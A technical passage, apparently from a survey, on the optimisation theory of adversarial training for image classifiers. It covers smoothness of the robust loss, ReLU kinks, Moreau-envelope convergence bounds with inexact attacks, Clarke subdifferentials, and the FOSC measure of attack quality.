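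For linear classifiers, whether this condition holds depends on the shape of the perturbation set:

- In an ℓ2 ball, the worst perturbation has length ε and points along −y·w. It turns gradually as the weights turn, at a rate of at most ε/r if ‖w‖₂ never falls below r. The robust loss is therefore smooth on any region that stays away from w = 0. Gradient descent that starts with a loss below the value at w = 0, and never raises it, cannot reach the kink.
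- In the ℓ∞ box, the worst perturbation sits at a corner, which the signs of the weights determine. It does not move at all until a weight changes sign, and then it jumps by 2ε in that pixel.

For general models, Kanai and colleagues use the implicit function theorem, which describes how the solution of an equation moves when its parameters change. If the worst perturbation lies strictly inside the set, and the loss curves downwards there by at least c in every input direction, then the worst perturbation moves at a rate of at most Lθx/c as the weights change. This makes φ locally smooth with constant Lθθ + Lθx²/c. The quadratic example from the first section, ½(θ − 1)² + θδ − ½δ², has Lθθ = Lθx = c = 1, so the formula gives 2. This is the rate at which φ's slope, 2θ − 1, changes.

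Kanai and colleagues also point out that a defence which flattens the loss around each input lowers c and so raises this constant. They suggest that this may help explain why adversarial training is hard. But the constant is again only an upper limit, and such a defence may also lower Lθx.

The same argument works on the boundary of an ℓ2 ball, given a similar condition on curvature. It fails on the boundary of an ℓ∞ ball, because the ℓ∞ norm is not twice differentiable. Kanai and colleagues conclude that the constraint is one cause of non-smoothness and that an ℓ∞ constraint is worse than an ℓ2 constraint.

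For linear models this is right, but for networks it is only partly right. At a corner of the box where the loss has a nonzero slope in every pixel, a small change in the weights leaves the signs of those slopes unchanged, so the corner remains a local maximum and the perturbation stays put. If only some pixels are at their limits, the same reasoning holds them there, and the implicit function theorem can handle the rest. A kink of φ requires the worst perturbation to jump, and it can do so without any help from the constraint. Take

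```
f(θ, δ) = θδ − (δ² − 1)²,   with δ in [−2, 2]
```

At θ = 0 the two worst perturbations are δ = −1 and δ = 1, both well inside the interval. The location of each peak in the loss moves smoothly with θ, at a rate of 1/8. But the right peak is higher when θ is positive and the left when θ is negative, so the slope of φ jumps from −1 to +1 at θ = 0.

Kanai and colleagues acknowledge that their result holds only while training keeps using the same local maximum, and that switching to another can make φ non-smooth even with an ℓ2 ball. The jumps in PGD come from the sign function. They attribute them to the clipping step, which is continuous.

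So φ does have kinks wherever maximisers switch, but between switches it can be as smooth as an ordinary loss. These arguments don't establish how often switches occur while a real network trains. Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They moved the weights of a trained ResNet-18 a short distance in two opposite directions, attacked the CIFAR-10 training images at both places, and compared the perturbations. Along a random direction the perturbations were nearly the same. Along the direction of greatest curvature they were much less alike, and the robust error rose sharply. The worst perturbations therefore seem stable in most directions but not in a few. However, the two sets of weights were a finite distance apart, so part of the difference could come from perturbations moving gradually rather than switching.

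### Kinks from ReLU units

The discussion so far assumes that f is differentiable in the weights. ReLU units break this assumption because their slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Liu and colleagues extend their bound to ReLU networks by adding two constants for these jumps. One applies even without an attacker, since ordinary training also crosses these jumps.

The maximum of several smooth functions can only have kinks where the slope increases, like the bottom of a V. ReLU units can also produce kinks where the slope decreases, as in −max(θ, 0) at θ = 0. Convergence proofs can handle the first kind through weak convexity, which the next section uses, but not the second.

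A perfect attack tends to land on ReLU kinks, which Mądry and colleagues dismissed because they occupy zero volume. As long as no unit switches on or off, the scores of a ReLU network are linear in the input, and cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores. A convex function on a region with flat sides reaches its maximum at a corner of that region. Some worst perturbation is therefore either at a corner of the box or at a point where at least one ReLU unit is exactly at its threshold.

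This can make the computed gradient wrong even where φ is smooth. Let f(θ, δ) = θ − |δ − θ|, with θ and δ between −1 and 1. Two ReLU units can compute the absolute value. The worst perturbation is δ = θ, so φ(θ) = θ and its slope is 1. But the partial gradient is 2 if the attack stops slightly above θ and 0 if it stops slightly below, no matter how small the value gap is.

Smooth activation functions remove this problem but leave the switches between maximisers, as the example with two peaks shows. Kanai and colleagues plotted the robust loss of a two-weight model with the swish activation, u·sigmoid(u), a smooth relative of ReLU. The smooth regions were larger for the ℓ2 ball than for the box, as in the linear case. The paper attributes one smooth region under the box to worst perturbations that lie in the box's interior. Where that happens in this model, the attacker can push the activation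 to its lowest possible value, about −0.28, so the loss is about 0.84 whatever the weights are. The surface there is smooth because it is flat, which leaves gradient descent no gradient to follow.

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the smoothness of the activation directly. The activations they used include softplus, (1/α)·log(1 + exp(αu)), whose maximum second derivative is α/4 and which approaches ReLU as α grows. They trained ResNet-18 and a wider network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three variants of adversarial training. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

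Robust accuracy was highest when the activation's maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. The decline above 10 fits the idea that near-kinks do harm. Yu and colleagues suggest that accuracy declined below 4 because those activations are too close to linear to fit the data well. A measure of the loss's curvature in the weights was lowest in the same range, so the smoothest activations did not give the smoothest loss. These results come from one training run per setting.

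### Measured curvature

The usual measure of curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. It gives the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Liu and colleagues estimated the top 20 eigenvalues for networks trained with different ε and found that these eigenvalues grew with ε on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

They also tracked the gradients during training. In the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, a larger ε meant smaller gradients, weights that stayed closer to their starting point, and a slower fall in robust error. In the last 2,000 updates, the gradients instead grew with ε, from almost zero without an attack. The early plateau resembles the result for linear models, where ignoring the input is optimal when ε is large. In ReLU networks the plateau can be permanent. If every unit in a layer is off for every training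 image, the layers before it receive no gradient and the layers after it produce constant outputs.

Liu and colleagues also prove, for logistic regression on data that is separable under attack, that curvature rises with ε in every direction. But their proof fixes the norm of the weights at 1 and treats the penalty as a constant. If the norm can vary, curvature can fall as ε rises. In the one-weight example at θ = −1, the second derivative of φ falls from 0.197 to 0.038 as ε goes from 0 to 0.6.

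Measured Hessians also leave out how the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Feng and Paudice note that they follow the standard practice of computing the Hessian with the adversarial examples held fixed, because differentiating through the attack takes too much computation. In the quadratic example, the second derivative in θ is 1 with δ fixed, but the second derivative of φ is 2. At a kink, the Hessian is finite on both sides and does not reflect the jump in the gradient at all.

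This may help explain a puzzling result in the same paper. In ordinary full-batch training with a constant learning rate η, the largest eigenvalue rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. Feng and Paudice trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with squared error and FGSM. In adversarial training the eigenvalue also rose at first, but then oscillated and drifted downwards, well below 2/η. Replacing the attack with random perturbations gave the ordinary pattern, so changing the inputs at every step was not enough to produce the difference.

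A loss can flatten to a low eigenvalue and still be hard to minimise, as the one-weight example shows. With ε = 1.2 and η = 0.1, the second derivatives on the two sides of the kink are 0.01 and 1.21, far below 2/η = 20, yet the weight never settles. Whether networks do the same is an open question. The result doesn't contradict the growth with ε that Liu and colleagues found, since they compared networks at the end of training, after reducing the learning rate.

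### Smoothing the loss

The simplest remedy for the early plateau is to start with a weak attacker. Liu and colleagues raise ε from zero to its target during training, on either a linear or a cosine schedule. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this lowered the robust error against a strong 100-step attack from 57.26% to 55.69% with the linear schedule and 56.16% with the cosine schedule. On MNIST with ε = 0.4, the cosine schedule lowered the error against a gradient-free attack from 19.58% to 16.78%.

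The ε schedule mattered most for small networks. The narrowest MNIST networks failed to train with a constant ε but gave competitive results with either schedule. Gradually raising the learning rate instead did not reliably help. The full method also restarts the schedule twice and combines the three resulting CIFAR-10 networks. Most of its gain comes from combining networks, because combining three trained with only learning-rate restarts already gave an error of 50.29%, against 49.71% with the cosine schedule for ε. These methods don't remove the kinks, because the final ε is the same.

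Kanai and colleagues smooth the loss itself with EntropySGD, an existing method that replaces the loss at θ by a kind of average over nearby weights:

```
F̃(θ) = −log ∫ exp( −φ(θ′) − (γ/2)·‖θ − θ′‖² ) dθ′
```

They prove that F̃ has no kinks if φ is never negative, as is the case for cross-entropy. The number γ sets how far the averaging reaches. Over three runs each, mean accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 rose from 48.0% to 49.2% with a ResNet-18 and from 51.9% to 53.3% with a wider network. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, accuracy under PGD rose from 53.1% to 59.1%.

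They attribute the gain to the smoother loss. But compared with ordinary adversarial training, EntropySGD had lower robust accuracy on the training images and higher robust accuracy on the test images. Easier minimisation should have raised the training accuracy, so at least part of the gain probably comes from less overfitting.

Plots of flatter losses are even weaker evidence. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) plots the loss along two random directions in weight space and finds that it fluctuates less with its method than with PGD training. But Liu and colleagues had already found that the robust loss looks flat along random directions, with the sharp changes confined to a few special ones.

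The hardest case for smoothness is an attacker who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount (an ℓ0 constraint). Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, argue that the robust loss is much rougher here than under ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ constraints, because two allowed perturbations can be much further apart. At the radii they list for CIFAR-10, the greatest Euclidean distance between two perturbations works out at about 27 for ℓ0, 7 for ℓ1 (which caps the sum of the absolute changes), 3.5 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ2.

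Their bound on the change in the gradient contains this distance multiplied by Lθx, plus a constant that does not depend on the attack. The constant remains when ε is zero, even though their assumptions make the loss smooth in that case, so the bound cannot show that the loss is rough.

Their measurements are more persuasive. The top ten Hessian eigenvalues were larger for ℓ0 than for the other three sets, even when the attacker could change only one pixel. But each network came from a different one-step training method, and only the ℓ0 training had collapsed, meaning that it produced networks with no defence against stronger attacks. The collapse could therefore have caused the roughness, rather than the other way round.

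Zhong and colleagues smooth the loss in two ways. Soft labels replace the single correct class with a probability for each class, which lowers their bound on the slope of the loss. A trade-off loss mixes the clean loss with the robust loss, which lowers their bound on jumps in the gradient. TRADES, an established variant of adversarial training, does both by adding to the clean loss a penalty for any difference between the predictions on clean and attacked images. The table gives the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks after one-step training, against a strong attack on 20 pixels. For the right-hand column, training also used a running average of the network's past predictions as a soft label.

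| Training loss | Accuracy | With soft labels from past predictions |
|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy on attacked images | 0.0% | 29.3% |
| trade-off loss | 2.6% | 30.3% |
| TRADES, attack on cross-entropy | 31.0% | 61.4% |
| TRADES, attack on the difference in predictions | 55.4% | 59.4% |

Adding random noise to the training images brought the best combination to 63.0% in 50 minutes of training. Twenty-step TRADES training reached 61.7% in five and a half hours, or 65.5% with the same additions.

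The theory does not predict this pattern. The trade-off loss is the change meant to reduce jumps in the gradient, but on its own it gave almost no improvement. Soft labels produced most of the improvement, although they leave the bound on those jumps unchanged. Changing what the attack maximises raised the accuracy of TRADES from 31.0% to 55.4% without changing the loss that updates the weights, and Zhong and colleagues attribute this gain to better adversarial examples.

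## Does training reach a stationary point if each attack is nearly optimal?

If the loss is smooth in the weights, training reaches a stationary point up to an error that shrinks with the value gap τ. The proof allows the robust loss to have kinks and single steps to raise φ, but it requires the attacks to come close to the global maximum of the loss. The guarantees are weaker for ReLU networks, which are not smooth in the weights.

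### Weak convexity

Suppose that f(θ, δ) is smooth in the weights with the same constant ℓ for every fixed δ (called Lθθ in the previous section). Then, for each fixed δ, the slope of f along any straight line in weight space falls at a rate of at most ℓ, while the slope of (ℓ/2)‖θ‖² rises at a rate of exactly ℓ. The slope of their sum therefore never falls, so the sum is convex in θ.

Each δ gives one such convex function of θ. The largest of several convex functions is also convex, since each function lies below its own chords and so below the chords of the maximum. The added term does not depend on δ, so

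```
φ(θ) + (ℓ/2)‖θ‖²  =  max over δ of [ f(θ, δ) + (ℓ/2)‖θ‖² ]
```

is convex, and averaging over the training examples keeps it convex. A function with this property is ℓ-weakly convex. The argument assumes nothing about how f varies with δ, so the inner problem can have any number of peaks.

A weakly convex function can have kinks like the bottom of a V, but not like the top of an upside-down V. A subgradient of φ at θ is now a vector v that satisfies, for every θ′,

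```
φ(θ′)  ≥  φ(θ) + v·(θ′ − θ) − (ℓ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²
```

At a kink, the subgradients of φ form the convex hull of the gradients of the pieces that meet there. Zero is a subgradient exactly where φ has no first-order descent direction, as Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018) note in *Stochastic subgradient method converges at the rate O(k^−1/4) on weakly convex functions*.

### Measuring nearness to a stationary point

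For a smooth loss, a small gradient means that a stationary point is near, but this fails at kinks. For example, the loss f(θ, δ) = θδ from the counterexample to descent gives φ(θ) = |θ|. Training from θ = 1.005 against perfect attacks with a step size of 0.01 brings the weight to 0.005 after 100 steps, and the weight then alternates between −0.005 and 0.005. This is as close to the minimum as this run can get with that step size, but the slope of φ is still 1 or −1, as steep as at the start.

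Fiez and colleagues point out that if "nearly stationary" means having a small subgradient, the only nearly stationary points may be the exactly stationary ones. Even at the best possible weights, the weight gradient at the perturbation an attack finds can be large. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) gives the example f(θ, δ) = 0.2θδ − cos δ, with δ between −2π and 2π. The robust loss is lowest at θ = 0, where δ = π and δ = −π are equally strong attacks. The weight gradients at these attacks are about 0.63 and −0.63.

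The Moreau envelope gives a better measure. It replaces φ(θ) by the lowest value available nearby, with a charge for distance:

```
φ_λ(θ) = min over w of [ φ(w) + ‖w − θ‖² / (2λ) ]
```

If λ is below 1/ℓ, the charge curves upwards faster than φ can curve downwards. The bracket is then a bowl with a single lowest point, the proximal point θ̂. The envelope has a gradient everywhere, even where φ has kinks, and this gradient is (θ − θ̂)/λ. Its length has a useful meaning:

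- The distance from θ to θ̂ is λ‖∇φ_λ(θ)‖.
- The robust loss at θ̂ is no higher than at θ.
- At θ̂, φ has a subgradient no longer than ‖∇φ_λ(θ)‖. The vector (θ − θ̂)/λ is one, because the slopes of φ and of the distance charge cancel at the lowest point of the bowl.

So if the envelope's gradient at θ is small, θ is close to a point that is nearly stationary for φ. The envelope also has the same minimum value as φ, at the same weights.

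For φ(θ) = |θ| and λ = 0.5, the envelope is θ² when θ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and |θ| − 0.25 outside that range. It rounds off the tip of the V. The envelope gradient registers the progress that the subgradient misses:

| θ | Length of the subgradient | Proximal point | Length of the envelope gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.005 (start) | 1 | 0.505 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| −0.005 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

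*Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (2024) uses the same measure for problems where the maximum φ may not be differentiable, because the usual definition of stationarity is too restrictive for such problems.

### What a nearly optimal attack provides

Let δ be the perturbation that the attack returns at weights θ, let g = ∇θ f(θ, δ) be the partial gradient there, and suppose that the loss at δ is within τ of the maximum. For any other weights θ′,

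```
φ(θ′)  ≥  f(θ′, δ)
       ≥  f(θ, δ) + g·(θ′ − θ) − (ℓ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²
       ≥  φ(θ) − τ + g·(θ′ − θ) − (ℓ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²
```

The first line holds because φ is the largest loss over all perturbations, the second because f is smooth in the weights, and the third because the value gap is at most τ. The result is the definition of a subgradient with an extra −τ, so the partial gradient at a nearly worst perturbation is a subgradient of φ up to an error of τ.

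This inequality concerns loss values, and g may be far from every true subgradient. With φ(θ) = |θ| and θ = 0.001, the worst perturbation is δ = 1. An attack that returns δ = −1 has a value gap of only 0.002, but its gradient is −1 instead of 1. The inequality still holds because −1 is the correct slope just across the kink at θ = 0. An attack with a small gap can return such a gradient only near the kink, where a step in the wrong direction does little harm.

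### One update, followed through the envelope

Let ψ be the envelope with λ = 1/(2ℓ), so that ψ(θ) = min_w [φ(w) + ℓ‖w − θ‖²] and ∇ψ(θ) = 2ℓ(θ − θ̂). Assume also that the weight gradients of f have norm at most R. One training update replaces θ by θ⁺ = θ − ηg, and we derive the resulting change in ψ in four steps.

1. The new envelope value ψ(θ⁺) is a minimum over w, so it cannot exceed the value at the old proximal point: ψ(θ⁺) ≤ φ(θ̂) + ℓ‖θ⁺ − θ̂‖².
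2. Inserting θ⁺ = θ − ηg and multiplying out the square turns the right-hand side into ψ(θ) + 2ℓη·g·(θ̂ − θ) + ℓη²‖g‖².
3. Let d be the distance from θ to θ̂. The inequality for nearly optimal attacks, with θ′ = θ̂, gives g·(θ̂ − θ) ≤ φ(θ̂) − φ(θ) + τ + (ℓ/2)d².
4. The bowl φ(w) + ℓ‖w − θ‖² curves upwards by at least ℓ, so its value at θ exceeds its lowest value by at least (ℓ/2)d². This gives φ(θ̂) − φ(θ) ≤ −(3ℓ/2)d².

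The last two moves combine to g·(θ̂ − θ) ≤ τ − ℓd². Since ‖∇ψ(θ)‖ = 2ℓd, the term ℓd² equals ‖∇ψ(θ)‖²/(4ℓ), and so

```
ψ(θ⁺)  ≤  ψ(θ) − (η/2)·‖∇ψ(θ)‖² + 2ℓητ + ℓη²R²
```

Each step lowers the envelope by an amount that depends on its gradient, minus one penalty for the imperfect attack and another for the finite step size. The envelope can't fall below the minimum of φ, so adding up the inequalities for the steps t = 0 to T limits how large the gradients can be on average:

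```
average of ‖∇ψ(θₜ)‖²  ≤  2·(ψ(θ₀) − min φ) / (η(T+1)) + 2ℓηR² + 4ℓτ
```

With a step size of η = γ/√(T+1) for some constant γ, the first two terms shrink like 1/√T, but the third doesn't shrink, so the bound never falls below 4ℓτ.

This matches the theorem in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* term for term. The published proof writes T for T + 1 in a few places, but the stated bound is correct. The proof adapts one by Davis and Drusvyatskiy, whose bound for exact subgradients is the same without the last term. Work before theirs had shown that subgradient steps approach stationary points of weakly convex functions, but had left the rate an open question. Their theorem also covers noisy gradients that are correct on average, as in training on small batches.

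The two extensions combine, because the inequality for nearly optimal attacks still holds when averaged over batches and random starts. Then τ is the average value gap over examples and starts. The gap can vary between steps, since each step's inequality contains only that step's gap, and the floor is 4ℓ times the average gap over the run. One can also start the count late in training, taking the weights at that point as θ₀. Weak attacks before that point then affect θ₀ but not the floor.

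The bound applies to the average step, so the theorem returns the weights from a step chosen at random. In practice, people keep the last or the best checkpoint. The theorem doesn't prove that the weights converge, or that the last weights are nearly stationary.

### How large the floor is

If ℓ = 10 and τ = 0.01, the floor on the average squared gradient is 4 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.4, which corresponds to an envelope gradient of length 0.63. To bring the length down to 0.1, the squared length must be 0.01, so τ can be at most 0.00025, even with unlimited training. The length scales with the square root of τ, so making the gradient ten times shorter requires a τ a hundred times smaller.

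The bound also depends on training time. If R = 1 and the initial loss is 2.3, the cross-entropy of a network that gives ten classes equal probability, the first two terms add up to about 4·√(23/T) with the best choice of γ. Training for 200 epochs on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 takes about 78,000 updates, which reduces these terms to 0.07. With τ = 0.01, the attack error then makes up most of the bound. Guaranteeing a gradient length of 0.1 would require a gap of 0.000125 and about 15 million updates, if the attack error and the training time each account for half of the bound.

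These values of ℓ and R are only illustrative. The curvature with respect to one layer of a multilayer network grows with the weights of the other layers, so ℓ is finite only while the weights stay in a bounded region.

The floor is not an artefact of a loose proof. Let a single weight θ lie near zero, and let the loss have two peaks in δ, at perturbations a and b:

```
f(θ, a) = −0.01 − 5θ²
f(θ, b) = 0.316·θ − 5θ²
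```

Both losses have ℓ = 10. At θ = 0 the worst perturbation is b, with a loss of 0, and an attack that ends at a has a value gap of 0.01. The gradient at a is zero, so training against this attack stays at θ = 0. But φ has a slope of 0.316 there, and the squared length of its envelope gradient is 0.632² ≈ 0.4, which equals the floor.

The choice λ = 1/(2ℓ) is also the best for this argument. With an envelope parameter of 1/r, where r > ℓ, the same steps give a floor of τ·r²/(r − ℓ), which is lowest at r = 2ℓ.

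### Steps that raise the robust loss

A training step may not lower φ, but the proof only needs it to move the weights towards the proximal point θ̂. The inequality g·(θ̂ − θ) ≤ τ − ‖∇ψ(θ)‖²/(4ℓ) guarantees this whenever the squared envelope gradient ‖∇ψ(θ)‖² is above the floor of 4ℓτ. A small enough step then lowers the envelope, even if φ rises.

The two-weight counterexample shows the difference. Its robust loss is φ(θ) = θ₂ + ½θ₁ + (3/2)|θ₁|. With λ = 0.5, the envelope near the kink works out at ψ(θ) = θ₂ + θ₁² − 0.25. Along the path from the second section, which starts at (0.01, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the two functions behave as follows:

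| Step | Weights | φ | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | (0.01, 0) | 0.02 | −0.250 |
| 1 | (−0.19, −0.1) | 0.09 | −0.314 |
| 2 | (−0.09, −0.2) | −0.11 | −0.442 |
| 3 | (0.01, −0.3) | −0.28 | −0.550 |

The first step raises φ because it crosses the kink and climbs the other side. The envelope is nearly flat across the kink, so its change mainly reflects the progress in θ₂, which the kink does not affect.

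Even the envelope need not fall at every step. In the example φ(θ) = |θ|, the weight ends up alternating between −0.005 and 0.005, where ψ has the same value, because the error from the finite step size cancels the decrease. Using the same kind of analysis, Fiez and colleagues describe the envelope as decreasing almost monotonically and conclude that their method has no limit cycles, in which training repeats a loop forever. With a constant step size, this conclusion has to allow for small loops like the one around zero. By contrast, methods that take single gradient steps on the weights and the perturbation together can enter limit cycles that don't shrink with the step size.

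### A gap to the global maximum

The theorem measures τ from the global maximum over the perturbation set. Ostrovskii, Barazandeh and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain*, restate the result as the number of calls to an oracle, a procedure that supplies the maximum. The number of calls needed to find a point whose envelope gradient is shorter than a target length is proportional to 1/target⁴, so halving the target requires sixteen times as many calls. They also remark that if the loss isn't concave in δ, one typically cannot evaluate φ even at a single point.

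For a deep network, the main obstacle is finding an upper limit on τ, because that requires an upper limit on φ. Running several attacks gives only a lower limit on φ, which is the highest loss any of them reaches. If one attack reaches a lower loss than another, its gap is at least the difference.

A closeness to some local peak is not enough, as an example from Ostrovskii and colleagues illustrates. They use it to compare definitions of a solution, but it also shows how training can go wrong:

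```
f(θ, δ) = θδ − δ³/3,   with δ in [−2, 2]
```

The robust loss φ is lowest at θ = 1, where it is 2/3. Suppose training starts there and the attack climbs from δ = 0 in small steps. The attack stops at the local peak δ = √θ, where the weight gradient is √θ. This is positive, so training lowers θ until it is close to zero, where the attack finds almost no loss and the weight gradient almost vanishes. But at θ = 0 the perturbation δ = −2 gives a loss of 8/3, four times the best possible value, and φ has a slope of −2. The attack found a local peak almost exactly at every step, but its value gap grew from zero to nearly 8/3.

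At the end of this path, near θ = 0, training looks converged by every measure computed with the attack, and only a stronger attack would reveal the gap.

### ReLU networks

The proof used smoothness in the weights to bound f(θ′, δ) from below, and this step fails even for a single ReLU unit. With input 1, target 1 and squared error, the unit's loss is (1 − max(θ, 0))², an example from *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2018). Its slope is 0 just to the left of θ = 0 and −2 just to the right. Because the slope drops suddenly, adding any multiple of θ² cannot make the function convex.

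Without smoothness, no general guarantee can have a floor that vanishes with τ. In the previous section's example, f(θ, δ) = θ − |δ − θ|, training never moves θ if the attack always stops slightly below the worst perturbation, because the partial gradient in θ is 0 however small the gap is. If the attack stops above and below equally often, the gradients 2 and 0 average to the correct slope of 1, so random starts can help here.

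Rounding off the tip of |δ − θ| restores the guarantee. If the rounded tip has curvature ℓ, only an attack with a gap of at least 1/(2ℓ) can halt training. The closer a smooth activation is to ReLU, the larger its ℓ and the more accurate the attack must be.

#### Clarke subdifferentials and tame functions

For functions with both kinds of kink, the Clarke subdifferential usually replaces the gradient. At θ, it is the convex hull of all limits of gradients taken at points approaching θ where the function is differentiable. A point is Clarke critical if this set contains zero. For weakly convex functions, this set equals the set of subgradients, and a critical point has no descent direction.

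Clarke criticality is generally a weaker condition than having no direction that lowers the loss to first order. For the single ReLU unit, the Clarke subdifferential at θ = 0 is [−2, 0]. It contains zero, so the point is critical, although increasing θ lowers the loss at an initial rate of 2. Every negative θ is also critical, because the unit is off and the loss is constant there. The top of an upside-down V is Clarke critical too.

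Davis and colleagues prove that the stochastic subgradient method still converges in this sense for a very broad class of functions. At each step, the method takes a vector from the Clarke subdifferential, adds random noise that averages to zero, and moves the weights in the opposite direction. The weights must stay bounded, and the step sizes must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as steps of 1/k do. Under these conditions, with probability one, every point that the weights keep returning to is Clarke critical, and the loss values converge.

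In the proof, as the steps shrink, the path of the weights follows a continuous curve that always moves against some vector in the Clarke subdifferential. The loss must fall along this curve until the curve reaches a critical point. The weights therefore cannot keep returning to a point that is not critical, because the loss would then have to fall below the value it is converging to.

The loss falls because of a chain rule, under which all vectors in the subdifferential give the same rate of change in the direction of travel at almost every moment. The rule fails for some strange functions, such as one whose Clarke subdifferential is the same interval at every point.

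To exclude these, Davis and colleagues consider semialgebraic functions, whose graphs can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. ReLU is semialgebraic. Sums and compositions of semialgebraic functions are also semialgebraic, as are their maxima over a box, so the robust loss of a ReLU network with squared error is too. Cross-entropy involves exponentials and logarithms, which belong to a wider class of "tame" functions that the theorem also covers.

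This result gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't bound the number of steps needed for the weights to get close to a critical point. It also assumes that each step uses an element of the Clarke subdifferential of φ, plus zero-mean noise. The partial gradient at the attacked input may not belong to that subdifferential, even when the attack is exactly optimal.

#### Exact attacks on ReLU networks

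Pauwels (2021), in *Conservative parametric optimality and the ridge method for tame min-max problems*, gives a small example of this failure. With F(θ, δ) = −|θ − δ|, the best δ is always θ, and the maximum is 0 for every θ. At that δ, the subgradients in θ with δ held fixed fill the interval from −1 to 1, so they give no information about the flat function that training should minimise.

His remedy is to differentiate with respect to the weights and the perturbation together and use only joint subgradients whose perturbation part is zero. In the example, the joint subgradients at θ = δ are the pairs (s, −s) with s between −1 and 1. The perturbation part, −s, is zero only if s = 0, so the update is 0, which is correct. For f(θ, δ) = θ − |δ − θ|, the same rule gives a slope of 1, which is also correct.

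Pauwels calls this the ridge method. Each step finds an exact maximiser, picks a joint subgradient of this kind, and moves the weights against its weight component. For tame losses, with bounded weights and step sizes that shrink to zero but have an infinite sum, he proves that the robust loss converges. He also proves that every limit point of the weights is stationary in the sense that zero is in the convex hull of the allowed updates from all the maximisers. Outside the tame class, he constructs a Lipschitz function whose maximum is φ(θ) = θ but for which 0 is an allowed update at every θ from 0 to 1, so the method can get stuck at any of these points.

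The standard training loop doesn't implement this rule. At a ReLU kink, automatic differentiation uses one fixed slope for the unit and does not compute a mixture that makes the input gradient vanish. Pauwels' theorem also requires an exact global maximiser at every step, and neither it nor the result of Davis and colleagues gives a convergence rate.

#### Inexact subgradients

In *Inexact subgradient methods for semialgebraic functions*, Bolte, Le and colleagues (2024) let each step use a vector within a fixed distance e of the Clarke subdifferential, so the error need not shrink over time. They assume that φ is semialgebraic, Lipschitz and bounded below, and that the points where the subdifferential comes close to zero lie within a bounded region. If e is small enough and the step sizes are small and shrink to zero with an infinite sum, the weights eventually stay within a distance C·e^ρ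 of the critical points, up to an error that vanishes with time. The positive constants C and ρ depend on the geometry of φ. A companion theorem covers constant step sizes, which are closer to practice, and gives the same distance in the limit of small steps.

This has a similar form to the floor of 4ℓτ, but the paper gives no formula for C or ρ and doesn't state how many steps are needed. For a loss with exponentials or logarithms, Bolte and colleagues state that a similar result holds, with a less explicit function of e in place of the power. The theorems cover exact full-batch errors, and the paper only sketches how to add random noise.

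The conditions also fit neural networks poorly. When every unit in a layer of a ReLU network is off for every allowed input, the loss is flat, and it stays flat however far the weights move in a direction that keeps those units off. The critical points then extend to infinity, which violates the assumption that they lie in a bounded region. The loss of a network with several layers is also not Lipschitz over the whole weight space.

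e and τ measure different errors. In the example θ − |δ − θ|, an attack can have an arbitrarily small gap while its gradient is off by 1. With φ(θ) = |θ| at θ = 0.001, an attack with a gap of 0.002 returned a gradient that was off by 2. Bolte and colleagues note that for the absolute value, the sequence can no longer be controlled once the subgradient error exceeds 1, because the error can reverse the direction of every step. When the value gap is bounded, such a reversal can happen only close to the kink.

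## How can one tell whether an attack has solved the inner problem?

Nobody can compute the value gap τ for a deep network, but it is easy to check whether the attack could still raise the loss by moving a little further. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma et al., ICML 2019) turns this check into a number called the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC).

### The definition and its closed form

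Let g = ∇δ f(θ, δ) be the input gradient at the perturbation δ that the attack returned. For a nearby perturbation δ′, the loss is approximately f(θ, δ) + g·(δ′ − δ). FOSC is the largest gain that this linear approximation predicts for any move within the perturbation set S:

```
c(δ) = max over δ′ in S of  g · (δ′ − δ)
```

Optimisation theorists call this quantity the Frank-Wolfe gap, after a method that repeatedly maximises a linear approximation over the allowed set. It is never negative, because choosing δ′ = δ gives a gain of zero.

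For the box from −ε to ε, the maximum has a simple formula. Only the term g·δ′ depends on δ′. Pixel j contributes gⱼδ′ⱼ to it, which is at most ε|gⱼ|, and reaches that value at δ′ⱼ = ε·sign(gⱼ). Adding up the pixels gives

```
c(δ) = ε‖g‖₁ − δ·g
     = sum over j of  |gⱼ| · ( ε − δⱼ·sign(gⱼ) )
```

In the second line, each pixel contributes the absolute value of the loss gradient in that pixel times the pixel's distance from the end of its allowed range towards which the loss rises. For an ℓ2 ball, ε‖g‖₂ replaces ε‖g‖₁.

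Take two pixels with ε = 0.1, a gradient g = (3, −1) and a perturbation δ = (0.1, 0.05). Then ε‖g‖₁ = 0.4 and δ·g = 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, so FOSC, the difference between them, is 0.15. All of it comes from the second pixel, whose perturbation is 0.05 although the loss rises towards −0.1. Changing that perturbation to −0.1 raises δ·g to 0.4 and lowers FOSC to 0 if the gradient stays the same. But if the loss peaks between the two values, the gradient may be (3, 1) at the new point. FOSC is then 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, higher than before.

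FOSC is zero when each pixel either has zero gradient or sits at the edge of its allowed range in the direction that increases the loss. The gradient norm would be a poor substitute because it is usually not zero at a maximum on the edge of the box.

### Bounds on the value gap

If the loss is concave in δ, its graph never rises above its linear approximation at any point, so no allowed perturbation can increase the loss by more than the FOSC value c(δ). An attack with a FOSC of 0.01 is therefore within 0.01 of the maximum loss. This bound can fail if the loss is not concave.

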